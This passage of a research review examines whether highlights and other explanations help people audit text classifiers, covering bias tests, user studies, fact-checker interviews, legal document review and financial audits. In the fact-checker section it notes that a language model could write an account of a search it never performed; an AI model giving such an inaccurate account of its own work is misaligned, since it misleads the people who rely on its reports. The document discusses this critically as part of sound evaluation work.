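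The researchers then tested whether highlighting methods gave identity words high scores when predictions were highly unfair, comparing 16 variants on five language models. For the best methods, the scores were generally strongly related to unfairness. These methods included deleting a word to see how the prediction changes, and measuring the size of a word's gradient while ignoring its direction. Methods that averaged the gradient's positive and negative parts did much worse. A method's faithfulness didn't determine how well it detected bias, so an auditor can't simply choose the method with the best faithfulness score.

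Highlights were unreliable for choosing the fairer of several models, perhaps partly because fairness has more than one meaning. Wang and colleagues retrained a classifier on extra copies of comments with the identity words swapped. This reduced the average change in its predictions when race words were swapped from 3.2 to 0.5 percentage points. But the share of toxic comments it missed differed by 18 percentage points between comments about black people and comments about white people, up from 10 before retraining. An auditor who looked only at how much weight the classifier gave to identity words could have approved the retrained model despite this larger gap.

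These tests also started from a list of identity words. They show that high scores on known words can indicate bias, but not that a person reading highlights would notice a shortcut nobody had thought of.

Nguyen and colleagues generate alterfactual explanations, which show a large change to a text that leaves its label the same, unlike counterfactuals. An alterfactual can support a claim such as "no matter which party the writer supports, the classifier does not call this hate speech". Their program finds the words that matter least to a prediction and replaces them with opposites or alternatives of the same kind. It keeps a replacement only if the label stays the same, the probability changes by no more than 5 percentage points and the sentence remains similar overall. The program succeeded for up to 95% of texts, and the researchers report that alterfactuals helped people compare the biases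 of different classifiers.

An auditor should be careful with such examples, because the program discards the replacements that do affect the prediction, and the auditor needs to see those too. An alterfactual is also evidence about only one text. In the three-feature example, replacing "migrant" doesn't change the label of a report that mentions both wages and passports, but it does change the label of a report that mentions only wages.

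An auditor can use highlights to find suspect words and swaps to test them. *UNMASK* (2026) automates a similar sequence, first looking for possible shortcuts and then checking their effect by rewriting texts with language models.

### Recognizing a poor classifier

Whether people can recognize a poor classifier from its highlights is a separate question. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, gave people three tasks:

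- **Choose the better classifier.** Participants saw a text that two classifiers had given the same label, with each classifier's most important words or phrases highlighted. They chose the classifier that seemed more reasonable.
- **Guess the prediction.** They saw only the top three words or phrases, without the rest of the text, and guessed which label the classifier had given.
- **Resolve an uncertain prediction.** They saw evidence for and against a low-confidence prediction, along with the probabilities, and guessed the true label without seeing the text.

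In one task, 367 online workers judged whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative. In the other, 121 people sorted abstracts of scientific papers into computer science, mathematics and physics; all were graduates or postgraduate students in these subjects or engineering. A right answer scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if hesitant, and a wrong answer lost the same amount. The classifiers' label was wrong in half of the cases.

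| Task and texts | Random words | LIME | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better classifier, reviews | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Better classifier, abstracts | −0.11 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Guess the prediction, reviews | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.69 (LIME) |
| Guess the prediction, abstracts | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.70 (LIME) |
| Uncertain prediction, reviews | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Uncertain prediction, abstracts | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.17 |

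The first task is the closest to auditing, and its results were poor. For reviews, no method was significantly better than highlighting random words, and participants hardly agreed with one another. For abstracts, the best results came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network to divide the output among the words. LRP applied to phrases helped people somewhat when both classifiers were right, with a score of 0.24, but it scored −0.01 when both were wrong.

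Participants also tended to prefer the classifier with more highlighted text, and some rated a classifier lower when its highlighted phrases began or ended in odd places. These features have little bearing on whether a classifier is sound.

However, the classifiers differed only modestly. The better ones had F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.94, and the worse ones 0.81 and 0.85. The worse classifier of reviews had simply received less training, so it may have relied on sensible words most of the time. A crude shortcut, such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting", might be much easier to recognize. Participants also compared the classifiers on one text at a time, whereas an auditor would look for patterns across many texts.

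In the second task, LIME's words led people to the classifier's label almost as effectively when the label was wrong (0.64 on both sets of texts) as when it was right (0.74 and 0.75). An auditor can therefore use them to learn what the classifier associates with a label, but not whether the label is right.

### Accepting random highlights

People may find it hard to recognize bad explanations because they can make sense of almost any highlighted words. In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, Rahimi and Jain (2022) surveyed 56 people through email lists. Participants saw ten product and restaurant reviews, each with a prediction of positive or negative and five highlighted words. In five reviews, the highlighted words were those with the highest gradient scores. In the other five, the researchers chose words at random,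 excluding the five with the highest scores. Participants said whether the highlighted words strongly supported the prediction.

On average, they accepted 4.02 of the five genuine explanations and 2.59 of the five random ones. Rahimi and Jain suspect that once people see a prediction, they invent connections between it and the highlighted words.

Participants could tell the difference to some extent, since they accepted 80% of the genuine explanations and 52% of the random ones. The model had 95% accuracy on its test data, so most of its predictions were probably right, and some participants may have agreed with the label without thinking much about the words. A random choice could also include an opinion word that narrowly missed the top five. Still, because participants accepted about half of the random explanations, one person's approval of a few highlighted texts is weak evidence that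 a classifier is sound.

Papenmeier (2019), in *Trust in automated decision making*, found that people sometimes trust a classifier less when its explanations are nonsensical. Her 327 participants played social media administrators and worked with classifiers of offensive tweets that were 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. With the 76% classifier, people who saw nonsensical explanations reported less trust and less understanding than those who saw truthful ones. With the other two, the type of explanation did not affect trust. Participants seem to have judged those two mainly by their results. That is reasonable for people who can see the errors, but auditors often use explanations because they have no labelled texts from the setting where the classifier will work.

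### Finding individual errors

An auditor could also look for wrong predictions one by one and then search for what they have in common. Highlights haven't helped much with this either. In the third task of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, every method scored between −0.25 and −0.55 when the uncertain prediction was wrong, so people usually guessed wrong as well.

In one of the exceptions, the classifier labelled an abstract as physics with a probability of 0.48 and gave the correct label, computer science, only 0.07. Its evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients", a phrase from machine learning. The participant recognized this and confidently chose computer science. A reader who knows the subject can therefore use weak evidence to detect an error.

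*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) reports a larger experiment with 480 untrained online workers. Each worker read 48 comments by Wikipedia editors and estimated what share of people would call each one toxic, choosing from four ranges. The right answers came from ratings by another 108 workers. The researchers chose many comments that the classifier had got wrong, so its accuracy on them was only 37.5%, and they warned participants that it was not entirely reliable.

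The classifier first selected passages, then based its prediction on them. Some participants saw all of these passages highlighted, and others saw only the single most useful one. A third version highlighted words that a simple word-based model identified as toxic, without using the classifier.

| Shown with the comment | Right range | Too low | Too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
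| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| All passages, no prediction | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and all passages | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
| Prediction and one passage | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
| Prediction and toxic words | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |

Highlights made no significant difference to accuracy. With 80 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, so a large benefit is unlikely. Seeing the prediction made people follow it more, whether it was right or wrong, and highlights didn't change this.

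Highlights did affect the kind of error people made. When participants weren't shown the classifier's prediction, highlights raised the share of answers that were too low from 27.6% to 35.3%. Carton and colleagues think that people focused on the highlighted text and overlooked the rest. The classifier highlighted little or nothing in comments it classified as harmless, and participants were less inclined to question missing evidence than evidence they could see. An auditor who reads only highlighted passages could similarly miss abuse that the classifier failed to detect.

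The only clear benefit was speed. Among people who saw the prediction, highlighting all the passages reduced the average time by 16%. But simply highlighting toxic words worked about as well, which suggests that the benefit didn't come from learning how the classifier had reached its prediction.

### Patterns in correct and incorrect predictions

If explanations of wrong predictions looked different from explanations of right ones, an auditor could use the difference as a warning sign. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) looked for such differences in a classifier of harmful comments on news websites. They trained it on 20,000 comments, tested it on 4,000 others, and examined selected predictions with SHAP and integrated gradients. They did this analysis themselves, without participants.

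The classifier was 94% accurate, but only because most comments were harmless. It flagged 314 comments, 118 of them harmless, and missed 120 of the 316 harmful ones. According to Dhara and Sheth, the explanations of false alarms concentrated on a single word, such as a swear word or a political term. For missed comments, which were often sarcastic or indirect, the explanations' scores were low and spread over many words.

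These patterns are plausible, but not yet reliable enough to use as a warning. The researchers chose representative examples and didn't count how often each pattern occurred. In their summary, they also describe the scores for correctly flagged comments as spread over several words, but in their SHAP analysis they found that a few explicit insults produced those predictions. If correct flags also depend on a few words, a concentrated explanation can't distinguish a false alarm from a correct flag. Counting how many of the 196 correct flags and 118 false alarms depended on one word would show whether the pattern is useful.

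### What domain experts could add

Testing can show that a classifier uses the word "migrant", but not whether it should. A labour inspector might accept the word as a sign of "abuse of vulnerability", since migrants can be easier to exploit, but not as a sign that an employer has confiscated passports. An auditor trained only in machine learning could easily misjudge both cases.

None of these experiments asked professionals to audit a classifier from their own field. The students and graduates who chose between classifiers of scientific abstracts came closest, since they were recruited for their knowledge of related subjects. In *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025), three experienced doctors reviewed explanations from a system that detects retracted biomedical articles. They judged whether each explanation was coherent and relevant and whether they agreed with it, but they didn't look for forbidden reasons.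 The doctors found the explanations reliable, although the paper warns that bias from the articles' metadata may also appear in them.

A better test would give inspectors several classifiers, some with a planted shortcut, such as relying on the name of the *Harbour Gazette*, and some without. One group would see predictions with explanations and the other would see predictions alone. The researchers could then count how many shortcuts each group identified and how often it reported one in a classifier that had none. They could also let both groups edit the texts and run them again, so that an inspector who suspects the newspaper's name could delete it and see whether the prediction changes.

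## Interviews and reports from systems built for review work

An explanation can help a reviewer only if it answers a question she has, when she can use the answer. Interviews are a good way to learn what those questions are and what stops people from using a tool, such as its price or the languages it handles. Developers' reports show what someone can build with real documents. But neither can establish that explanations improve decisions, partly because people are poor judges of their own performance, including how much time a tool saves them.

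### What people who build classifiers want

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people with experience of explaining language models. Seven were data scientists, two were engineers, five were university researchers, and one oversaw models at a financial company. None of them had the job of reviewing documents with a classifier's help.

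The interviewees did not agree on what "explainability" means. Seven of the 15 treated it as interchangeable with "interpretability", while the others separated the two. Ten said that explainability concerns the reasons for a model's output, and ten said that interpretability concerns the model's inner workings. This could cause trouble when a customer asks for an "explainable" classifier, because the customer may want a reason for each decision while the developer may think that a model with simple inner workings is enough.

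Thirteen interviewees wanted explanations at least partly to justify a model's output, for instance to win users' trust or comply with regulations. One data scientist wanted "to remove the blockage of the AI implementations and reassure the clients". A persuasive explanation could do this even if it did not accurately reflect how the model reached its output.

The interviewees mainly wanted explanations to be faithful and simple, two goals that can conflict. They also found it hard to judge how good an explanation was. They mentioned the lack of agreed measures, of benchmarks for comparing methods, and of texts in which people had marked the evidence.

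Eleven of the 15 interviewees (73%) said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. Eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient methods, mostly to explain classifiers. The interviews took place between December 2023 and September 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about the explanations that current language models write. It also comes from a small group of volunteers, out of 94 people the researchers contacted. Dhaini and colleagues advise caution with the percentages.

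Interviewees complained of some obstacles unrelated to the quality of explanations: slow calculations, unmaintained software, and unclear legal requirements. Other obstacles came from the reader's lack of expertise. An engineer who explains a model's decisions about medical texts, for instance, may not know enough medicine to understand the explanations. Interviewees therefore wanted different explanations for different users, but the researchers didn't ask those users what they needed.

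### A tool that fitted the workflow

A master's thesis shows how an explanation tool can suit people's work without giving them the insight they need. Nelen (2024), in *Developing a user-centered explainability tool to support the NLP Data Scientist*, built a tool called HELMET at the publisher Elsevier, after interviewing data scientists about their work. They could run a language model in their usual programming environment and look at three kinds of explanation in a web browser:

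- **Uncertainty:** colours showed how confident the model was in each word or part of a word it wrote.
- **Word importance:** scores showed how much each part of the input had contributed to the output.
- **Contrast:** scores showed which parts of the input had led the model to choose one word over another that the user specified.

Nine data scientists from three teams at Elsevier tried HELMET on a dataset for testing fairness and were asked to judge from the explanations how biased the model was. All nine agreed that the tool fitted into their existing workflow. They liked having the explanations in a separate application, which they could also show to colleagues who didn't program.

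Participants mostly agreed that the explanations helped them understand how the model worked, but they rated all three kinds relatively poorly for showing how accurate the model was. Nelen concludes that the explanations didn't provide the insights needed to improve the model's accuracy or to act on an analysis of its errors. One participant said of the uncertainty colours, "It would be good to know what the problem is that it can solve."

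This conclusion seems to conflict with the finding that eight of the nine said the tool would help with analysing errors and improving prompts. They may have valued being able to compare their results in one place more than the explanations themselves. Word scores for single answers are also a weaker test of fairness than swapping the groups in many texts.

Nelen evaluated his own tool with employees of the company where he built it, so some of the praise may have been politeness. The criticism is more convincing for the same reason. The evaluation measured participants' satisfaction rather than their performance, so it does not show whether they judged the model's fairness correctly.

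### What fact-checkers ask for

Fact-checkers are closer to document auditors, since they use software to help them judge individual claims. For *Show Me the Work*, researchers interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents in June and July 2024. The participants had between two and 12 years' experience, and each described how they had checked a recent claim. What they wanted explained depended on the stage of the work:

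| Stage | What the software does | What fact-checkers want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Finding claims | Monitors social media and debates | Usually little, because a poor suggestion costs them little |
| Finding evidence | Searches for sources and extracts information from them | Which sources it checked, what it searched for, and why a source is relevant and credible |
| Reaching a verdict | Predicts whether a claim is false or a video is fake | Which evidence it used, how that leads to the verdict, and why it is uncertain |
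| Publishing | Edits and summarizes articles | Enough detail for readers to repeat the check |

Highlights provide very little of this. Suppose a fact-checker wants to know whether the *Harbour Gazette* report is true. Highlighting "collected their passports" shows her where the accusation is, which she already knew. She needs to know whether the software found a court record, a statement from the plant or an account from another worker, and where it looked without success. A highlight can explain why a report was labelled "retention of identity documents", but the evidence that the report is true lies outside its text. Similarly, tags couldn't explain unfamiliar slang to Snapchat's moderators.

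Highlights are more useful once the software has found the evidence. Several fact-checkers wanted it to point to the exact passage, image region or moment in a video that led to its verdict, so they could check it themselves. One Polish fact-checker wanted timestamps and screenshots that she could also show her readers.

Participants also wanted reasons for a system's uncertainty. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a score of 70% alone would make him more sceptical, but he would welcome a reason for it, such as the report behind the verdict coming from a scientist with many retracted papers. A fact-checker can't tell from a score whether to look for a better source, consult an expert or abandon the claim. However, an Indian fact-checker said that a high score made him more confident when he already suspected that a video was fake.

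Five participants ran the same material through several tools because they couldn't tell when to trust any one of them. This is sensible, but agreement between tools is weaker evidence if they were trained on similar data. Seven participants wanted to know what data a tool had been trained on, partly to judge whether it would work for their language or region. A Nigerian journalist said that most AI tools did not understand African accents.

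### A record of the search

Fact-checkers show readers how they reached a verdict, and nine of the ten wanted software to explain its process too. But they didn't want a technical description of the model. One American journalist couldn't follow the 20-page academic paper about deep learning that came with a tool she had used. She would have preferred to read that the tool had searched a person's tweets from the past 12 months and narrowed them down with particular keywords.

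A language model could easily write such an account without having done the search. The same journalist worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Three other participants would accept an easy-to-follow explanation even if it did not reflect how the tool worked.

Software can avoid part of this conflict by automatically saving each search query and the pages it returned. This list is easy to read, and it is accurate because the program saves it instead of asking the model to describe what it did. A fact-checker can then repeat the search and notice an obvious source that the tool missed. The list would still not show how the model weighed the sources to reach its verdict.

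Fact-checkers' own explanations also leave out some of what they did. Participants said that research can be chaotic, whereas the published article takes the reader through a logical series of steps. Readers can still use the article to check the result. By that standard, a useful explanation from software would let the fact-checker verify the verdict without relying on the model.

Some participants also couldn't afford the best tools, and some avoided paid tools because readers couldn't use them to repeat the check. Four participants worried that an explanation of a tool's process would be too complex or take too long to understand. Many of the participants' remarks were about tools for detecting fake images and videos, so their needs may differ somewhat from those of people who work only with text. They were also describing explanations they hadn't yet used, and might ignore some of them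 under deadline pressure.

### Finding the passage that makes a document relevant

In American lawsuits, the parties often have to search huge numbers of emails and other files for those that fall within a legal request. Lawyers call these documents "responsive". One relevant passage is enough to make a long document responsive, so an attorney who sees that passage first may not need to read the rest.

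Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, describe a system that looks for such passages:

1. Attorneys label a set of documents as responsive or not.
2. A simple classifier learns from these labels which words are typical of responsive documents.
3. The classifier scores the remaining documents, and the system selects those above a cut-off.
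4. The system divides each selected document into overlapping passages of 50, 100 or 200 words.
5. The same classifier scores each passage as if it were a complete document, and the attorney sees the passages with the highest scores.

The attorneys don't have to mark passages for training, because the classifier learns only from labels for whole documents. The researchers also tried scoring a passage by how much the document's score falls without it. If $D(d)$ is the score of document $d$ and $D(d - s)$ its score without passage $s$, the passage's score is

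$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{D(d) - D(d - s)}{D(d)}\right)$$

They give an example from the public emails of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida. A classifier for emails about protecting manatees gave one email chain a score of 34.82 out of 100. Without one passage about boat races in manatee habitat, the score fell to 2.92. The passage therefore scored (34.82 − 2.92) / 34.82, or 0.92, so it accounted for nearly all of the document's score.

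The researchers tested the system with 688,294 documents from a finished legal case. Attorneys had labelled 41,739 of them responsive and noted the reason for each, usually by copying a passage. The researchers kept the 57% of responsive documents whose passages had 10 to 250 words and appeared exactly in the text. They set the cut-off so that the classifier would find 75% of the responsive documents. A passage from the system counted as correct if it overlapped the attorney's passage by more than half the length of the shorter one.

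| Passages shown | 50 words each | 100 words each | 200 words each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best one | 33% | 42% | 54% |
| Best two | 46% | 56% | 68% |
| Best three | 56% | 66% | 77% |
| Best five | 67% | 77% | 87% |

*Share of correctly selected documents in which the passages shown included the attorney's passage.*

Combining several ways of scoring passages improved these results by less than one percentage point.

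The system's 33% success rate with a single 50-word passage is much better evidence that the classifier can find what the attorney found than its 87% with five 200-word passages. The average document was only about 1,000 words long, and five 200-word passages cover at least 600 words even if they overlap as much as possible. By a rough calculation, five random passages of that length would include a 50-word reason about three-quarters of the time in an average document, while a single random 50-word passage would succeed only about 5% of the time.

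Mahoney and colleagues conclude that for at least a third of all documents to be reviewed, lawyers would need to read only the 50-word passage. Their experiment doesn't support a claim that broad, because they measured success only in documents that were responsive. The classifier also selects documents that aren't responsive, and each of these has a highest-scoring passage too. A lawyer may have to read such a document in full before rejecting it. But the test could also underestimate the system, because a document may contain several relevant passages and the attorney may have copied only one.

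No attorneys used the system in the experiment, and the researchers did not measure review time. Four of the five researchers worked for Ankura, the consulting company that developed the software, so their statement that explanations can "drastically enhance the overall quality and speed" of review is a developer's claim about its own product. They also report that clients had used the company's wider platform in more than 130 legal matters, but this doesn't show that the explanations helped.

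The system may also help find responsive documents that the classifier missed. The manatee emails scored below the usual cut-off of 50 because most of the chain was about administration, but the relevant passage scored 86.95 on its own. Someone checking the classifier could look for high-scoring passages in the documents it rejected. The researchers say this also worked in confidential cases, but they don't report how many missed documents they found or how many false alarms they had to read.

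### Explaining suspicious company accounts

Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts are accurate. They record any problem they find in the audit report as an adverse remark, such as a statement that the company has understated its losses. *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation* (Jadhav, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built using these remarks, which flags suspicious accounts and suggests what to check. The researchers work for TCS Research, part of an Indian technology company.

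The researchers collected accounts and audit reports from 2,292 listed Indian companies for each year from 2010 to 2014, or 11,460 sets of accounts. Nobody had labelled the accounts as accurate or misleading, so the researchers created labels automatically. They trained a text classifier to recognize adverse remarks, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.80 on 500 sentences that people had labelled. The classifier also generates a sentence explaining each label, but the researchers didn't evaluate those explanations.

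Accounts received the label "misinformation" if the classifier and a separate language model both identified at least two sentences in the audit report as adverse remarks. This was true of 2,727 sets of accounts, or 23.8%. (The paper gives 19.8%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

The system detects suspicious accounts from the numbers alone. Its most successful model uses a company's other figures to predict its short-term debts as a share of its assets. Each year, it flags the 20 companies whose reported values are furthest from the predictions. On average, 83% of the flagged companies had the misinformation label for that year or the next. The best standard method for finding unusual data reached 56%.

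These results have three main weaknesses:

- **Choice of model.** The 83% belongs to the best of 20 combinations of method and target, and the researchers compared them on the same data. Another combination reached only 47%.
- **Coverage.** Twenty companies a year is less than 4% of the roughly 545 that had the label each year, so the figure doesn't show how many problems the system would miss.
- **Meaning of the label.** The researchers also count it as an adverse remark if an auditor writes that a company can't meet its financial obligations. A company can be in serious trouble and report it honestly, so the system may partly be detecting financial distress.

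The labels also contain only problems that auditors noticed. If the system found a false figure they had missed, the evaluation would count the finding as a mistake, even though it would be especially valuable.

### From unusual figures to audit suggestions

For each flagged company, the system tries to identify the figures that make its accounts unusual. The best method builds 1,000 trees that repeatedly split the companies at random, using one financial figure at a time. An unusual company is separated from the others after only a few splits, and the method selects up to five figures whose contribution to that separation was unusual.

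The researchers then search past audit reports for adverse remarks about the same figures. For one company, the explanation included its short-term provisions, meaning money set aside for expected costs. In an earlier report, an auditor had remarked that a company had made no provision for pending sales tax. The system could turn this into the suggestion "Check if provisions for pending taxes have been made." This is more useful to an auditor than a list of unusual figures because she can follow it up directly.

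Jadhav and colleagues evaluated the explanations by comparing the selected figures with those mentioned in the company's own adverse remarks. The best method had an average F1 score of 0.24, compared with 0.11 for both SHAP and LIME. The auditor had criticized only about a quarter of the figures this method selected.

Even the average of 0.24 is probably too high. The researchers started with 20 flagged companies but calculated scores for only seven. They left out companies without enough agreed adverse remarks and companies for which none of the five explanation methods had selected a single correct figure. According to their earlier results, 19 of the 20 had the misinformation label, so most of the 13 missing companies were probably left out because the explanation methods failed. If that was true of 12 of them, counting each as zero would lower the average to about 0.09.

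No auditors tested the system, and the researchers leave collecting auditors' feedback to future work. They expect the system to reduce the time, effort and subjectivity of auditing, but this is another unmeasured claim by developers. A trial could give auditors the suggestions at the start of an audit, then count how many led to a real problem and how many hours auditors spent on the ones that did not. It could also check whether auditors who followed the suggestions missed problems elsewhere in the accounts.

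## Designing explanation interfaces for expert reviewers

The designer of a screen for labour inspectors must decide what to mark in a report, when to show the marks and what an inspector can do if she disagrees. No researcher has tested these choices with labour inspectors. Studies with moderators, clinicians and people with legal training provide evidence on a few of them, but for most there is evidence only from lay people, or none.

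### Words, phrases or passages

Highlighting methods usually score single words, but these scores can be slow to calculate and hard to interpret. The *Harbour Gazette* report has 46 words, including the newspaper's name, so calculating exact Shapley values would require about 70 trillion combinations. Treating the three sentences and the newspaper's name as four separate units reduces this to 16. This loses detail, because a single score for the second sentence can't show whether the collection of the passports or the locked office mattered more.

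*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users choose which units of text to score. They start with words, sentences or paragraphs, then select any phrase they want to score separately. The tool removes different combinations of units, asks a language model for ten answers to each version, and estimates Shapley values from the share of answers that match a target. It also draws deletion and insertion curves so users can check how faithful the result is.

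In the researchers' example, a model correctly advised a customer against a restaurant. Sentence scores highlighted one sentence about the restaurant's speciality, steak tartare, and another about the customer's dislike of raw meat. The user then separated phrases such as "signature and only dish" to check that the model had taken into account that the restaurant served nothing else. The faithfulness score rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

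Boyle and colleagues tested the tool in two stages. First, ten people used it to explain a model's answers on five kinds of task. The six who had worked with machine learning rated its ease of use at 5.0 out of 7, and the four novices rated it 3.0, although both groups found it helpful. Four other people, who all worked with AI, then compared explanations from the first stage with those from two automatic methods. They preferred the human-made explanations 64% of the time, and those from the automatic methods 28% and 8% of the time.

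The "experts" in this study knew about machine learning, not about the subject of the documents. A labour inspector might find the tool as difficult as the novices did, and she has no time to choose units for every report. The tool would better suit a model auditor, who could make the newspaper's name a separate unit. But he should avoid regrouping words until the highlights look sensible, because that selects for plausibility. The curves only partly protect against this because, as Boyle and colleagues acknowledge, both they and the scores come from removing text.

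The best evidence favours giving document auditors explanations made of whole sentences. The clinicians who rated explanations of psychosis predictions found a single sentence much easier to interpret than a heatmap of words, although they didn't use either to make a diagnosis.

### Linking evidence to a rule

Moderators worked faster when passages were tagged with the part of the rule they related to, but not when they were shown the rule's text. This is good evidence from professionals for tagging passages this way. For the passports, the tags could be "holder", "document" and "means of control". An empty tag might prompt an inspector to look for what is missing, but this is a guess.

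"Evidence in this report" is a better heading for the evidence than "Why the classifier flagged this report" because an inspector can check whether it is true. The other heading may be false, as it would be for the classifier that relied on the newspaper's name. Nobody seems to have tested whether professionals notice the difference, but using the better heading takes no extra work.

### One report or the whole model

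A screen can explain a single prediction or show which words matter to the model in general. Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2024), in *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?*, compared three layouts for a classifier of misogynistic and racist sentences:

- **Single case:** the sentence with words in green if they counted towards the label and red if they counted against it.
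- **Whole model:** a list of the words with the highest total scores across the training data.
- **Combined:** the highlighted sentence, followed by the list.

The researchers randomly assigned 114 online workers to the layouts. Each person rated how much they agreed with the labels of 20 sentences, first without an explanation and then with one. No layout significantly changed the ratings, and none had a significantly larger effect than the others.

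This is weak evidence that the layout doesn't matter. The researchers chose the group size to detect a large difference, 0.84 standard deviations. The degrees of freedom in their results also suggest that they analyzed each sentence with and without its explanation as two different sentences, which would lose much of the benefit of asking everyone twice. Many of the sentences were obviously offensive, so explanations were unlikely to change anyone's mind. The study also measured agreement with the label rather than whether people judged the sentences correctly.

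Freitas dos Santos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a classifier of fake hotel reviews. Explanations of its decisions on single reviews didn't help people predict those decisions, but information about the whole model helped them edit reviews to lower the classifier's confidence. A model auditor needs this general knowledge more than an inspector does, so it seems reasonable to show the inspector the explanation of a single case and keep information about the whole model on a separate screen. No experiment has tested this arrangement with experts.

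### Words that puzzle the reader

Even a faithful highlight can make no sense to the reader. In a classifier of product reviews, "problems" may count as positive because satisfied customers write "no more problems". In reviews of car parts, "fit" may count as negative because customers mostly mention it when a part doesn't fit. *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) introduces a way to find such words and reports tests of how to explain them.

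The researchers looked for puzzling words by using a language model called BART to rate how positive each word sounded, then finding words that the classifier treated differently. BART's ratings of 600 words correlated at 0.91 with people's judgments, so software could warn a designer about many puzzling words before any user sees them.

The researchers then divided 300 online workers into six groups. Each person judged whether four puzzling words counted as positive or negative, and listed situations where a reviewer might use each word that way. One group had no help and was right half the time, no better than guessing. The table shows where the other groups did significantly better than that group.

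| Help with the word | Better at judging its direction | Better at listing valid situations |
|---|---|---|
| Pie chart of positive and negative reviews containing it | Yes | No |
| Sample reviews | No | Yes |
| Common phrases, such as "no more problems" | Yes | Yes |
| Pie chart and sample reviews | Yes | No |
| Pie chart and common phrases | Yes | Yes |

The pie chart almost gives away the answer to the first question, so answering it correctly shows little understanding. People who saw the chart with sample reviews or phrases found the system easier to understand and more trustworthy, but people who saw only the chart did not. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone can persuade people that a model is right to use a word without helping them understand why.

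Every word in the test was genuinely useful to the classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether these aids help people reject a bad clue. For the classifier that relied on the name of the *Harbour Gazette*, a pie chart would show that nearly all of the newspaper's reports carried the label, which would make the shortcut look justified. Sample reports would show that the name appears at the top of every article, whatever the article says about passports.

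*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes pairing an explanation with another that corrects the misunderstanding the first is likely to cause. A chart shown with example phrases would be such a pair, but common phrases may be hard to find for rare labels, such as the retention of identity documents.

### Text or graphics

A designer can present the same scores as a chart or as sentences. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared the two for a tool that assesses cancer risk, which is not a text classifier. Both the general public and people with some medical training tended to prefer text to charts, but the study found no evidence that the format affected how well they understood the explanations. Robbemond, in a thesis on judging whether statements are credible, found that text and audio explanations were more effective than graphics, and that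 combining graphics with text or audio also worked well.

Collaris, Liang and colleagues note in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* that SHAP's more advanced charts show how individual scores add up to a prediction, but may be harder to read than a plain bar chart. An inspector rarely needs to know how the scores add up.

The evidence for giving professionals written explanations is mostly about preference. The psychosis clinicians liked a chart combined with a written narrative best, and the experiment with journalists was too small to show whether free text improves accuracy.

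A designer could keep a written explanation from adding claims that aren't in the document by filling the blanks in a fixed sentence with quotations from it, for example, "According to the report, [the plant manager] has [their passports] and [keeps them in a locked office]." The explanation should be easy to read and check, but this method is untested.

### Asking the system questions

*INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a chat interface that lets people question a classifier. Users can ask, for example, which words mattered most, how to change the prediction or what kinds of mistake the model makes. The program matches each question to one of its operations, runs it and inserts the result into a prewritten reply. Most answers therefore come from a calculation, but a separate language model writes the free-text justifications.

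The best version of the program correctly interpreted 79% to 84% of users' questions, depending on the dataset. Current language models would probably do better, but a chatbot that wrote an answer without running the calculation would lose the main advantage of this design.

Ten students with backgrounds in computing or computational linguistics tried the system. They rated 69% of the summaries of the model's mistakes as helpful, compared with 63% of the free-text justifications and 42% of the word scores. They rated only 27% of the counterfactuals as helpful, partly because the program often failed to find a change that altered the label.

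In a second test, six people, four of whom had co-written the paper, read a text and one or more explanations, then guessed what the model had predicted. Their accuracy was between 84% and 95%, depending on the type of explanation, and they typically took about four turns to decide. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that people often need several explanations. However, nobody guessed without explanations, and the models were right on roughly 70% to 80% of texts, so someone who ignored the explanations and gave the correct label would also have done well.

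Four rounds of chat would be reasonable for a model auditor investigating a suspicious pattern, but an inspector with a short news report could reread it in less time. She might prefer a few buttons for common requests, such as "show similar reports". The chat interface already offers ready-made questions, but nobody has tested how buttons compare with free conversation when experts use them.

### Before or after the first judgment

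If an inspector sees the evidence as soon as she opens a report, it can guide her reading. If she has to form her own opinion first, she may be less likely to accept a wrong label. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make people think before they follow advice, which they call cognitive forcing functions:

- **First decision:** people answer on their own, then see the advice and can change their answer.
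- **Delay:** the advice appears only after a wait.
- **Optional reveal:** people see the advice only if they ask for it.

The participants were 199 online workers who chose healthier ingredients for meals. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought. An office that chose software by staff preference could therefore reject the version that best reduces overreliance.

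The experiments with professionals don't settle the question, because the moderators all saw tags immediately and the people who checked contracts all had to wait before they could ask for a prediction. The contract experiment does suggest that people often don't use an optional prediction, even when the model is more accurate than they are.

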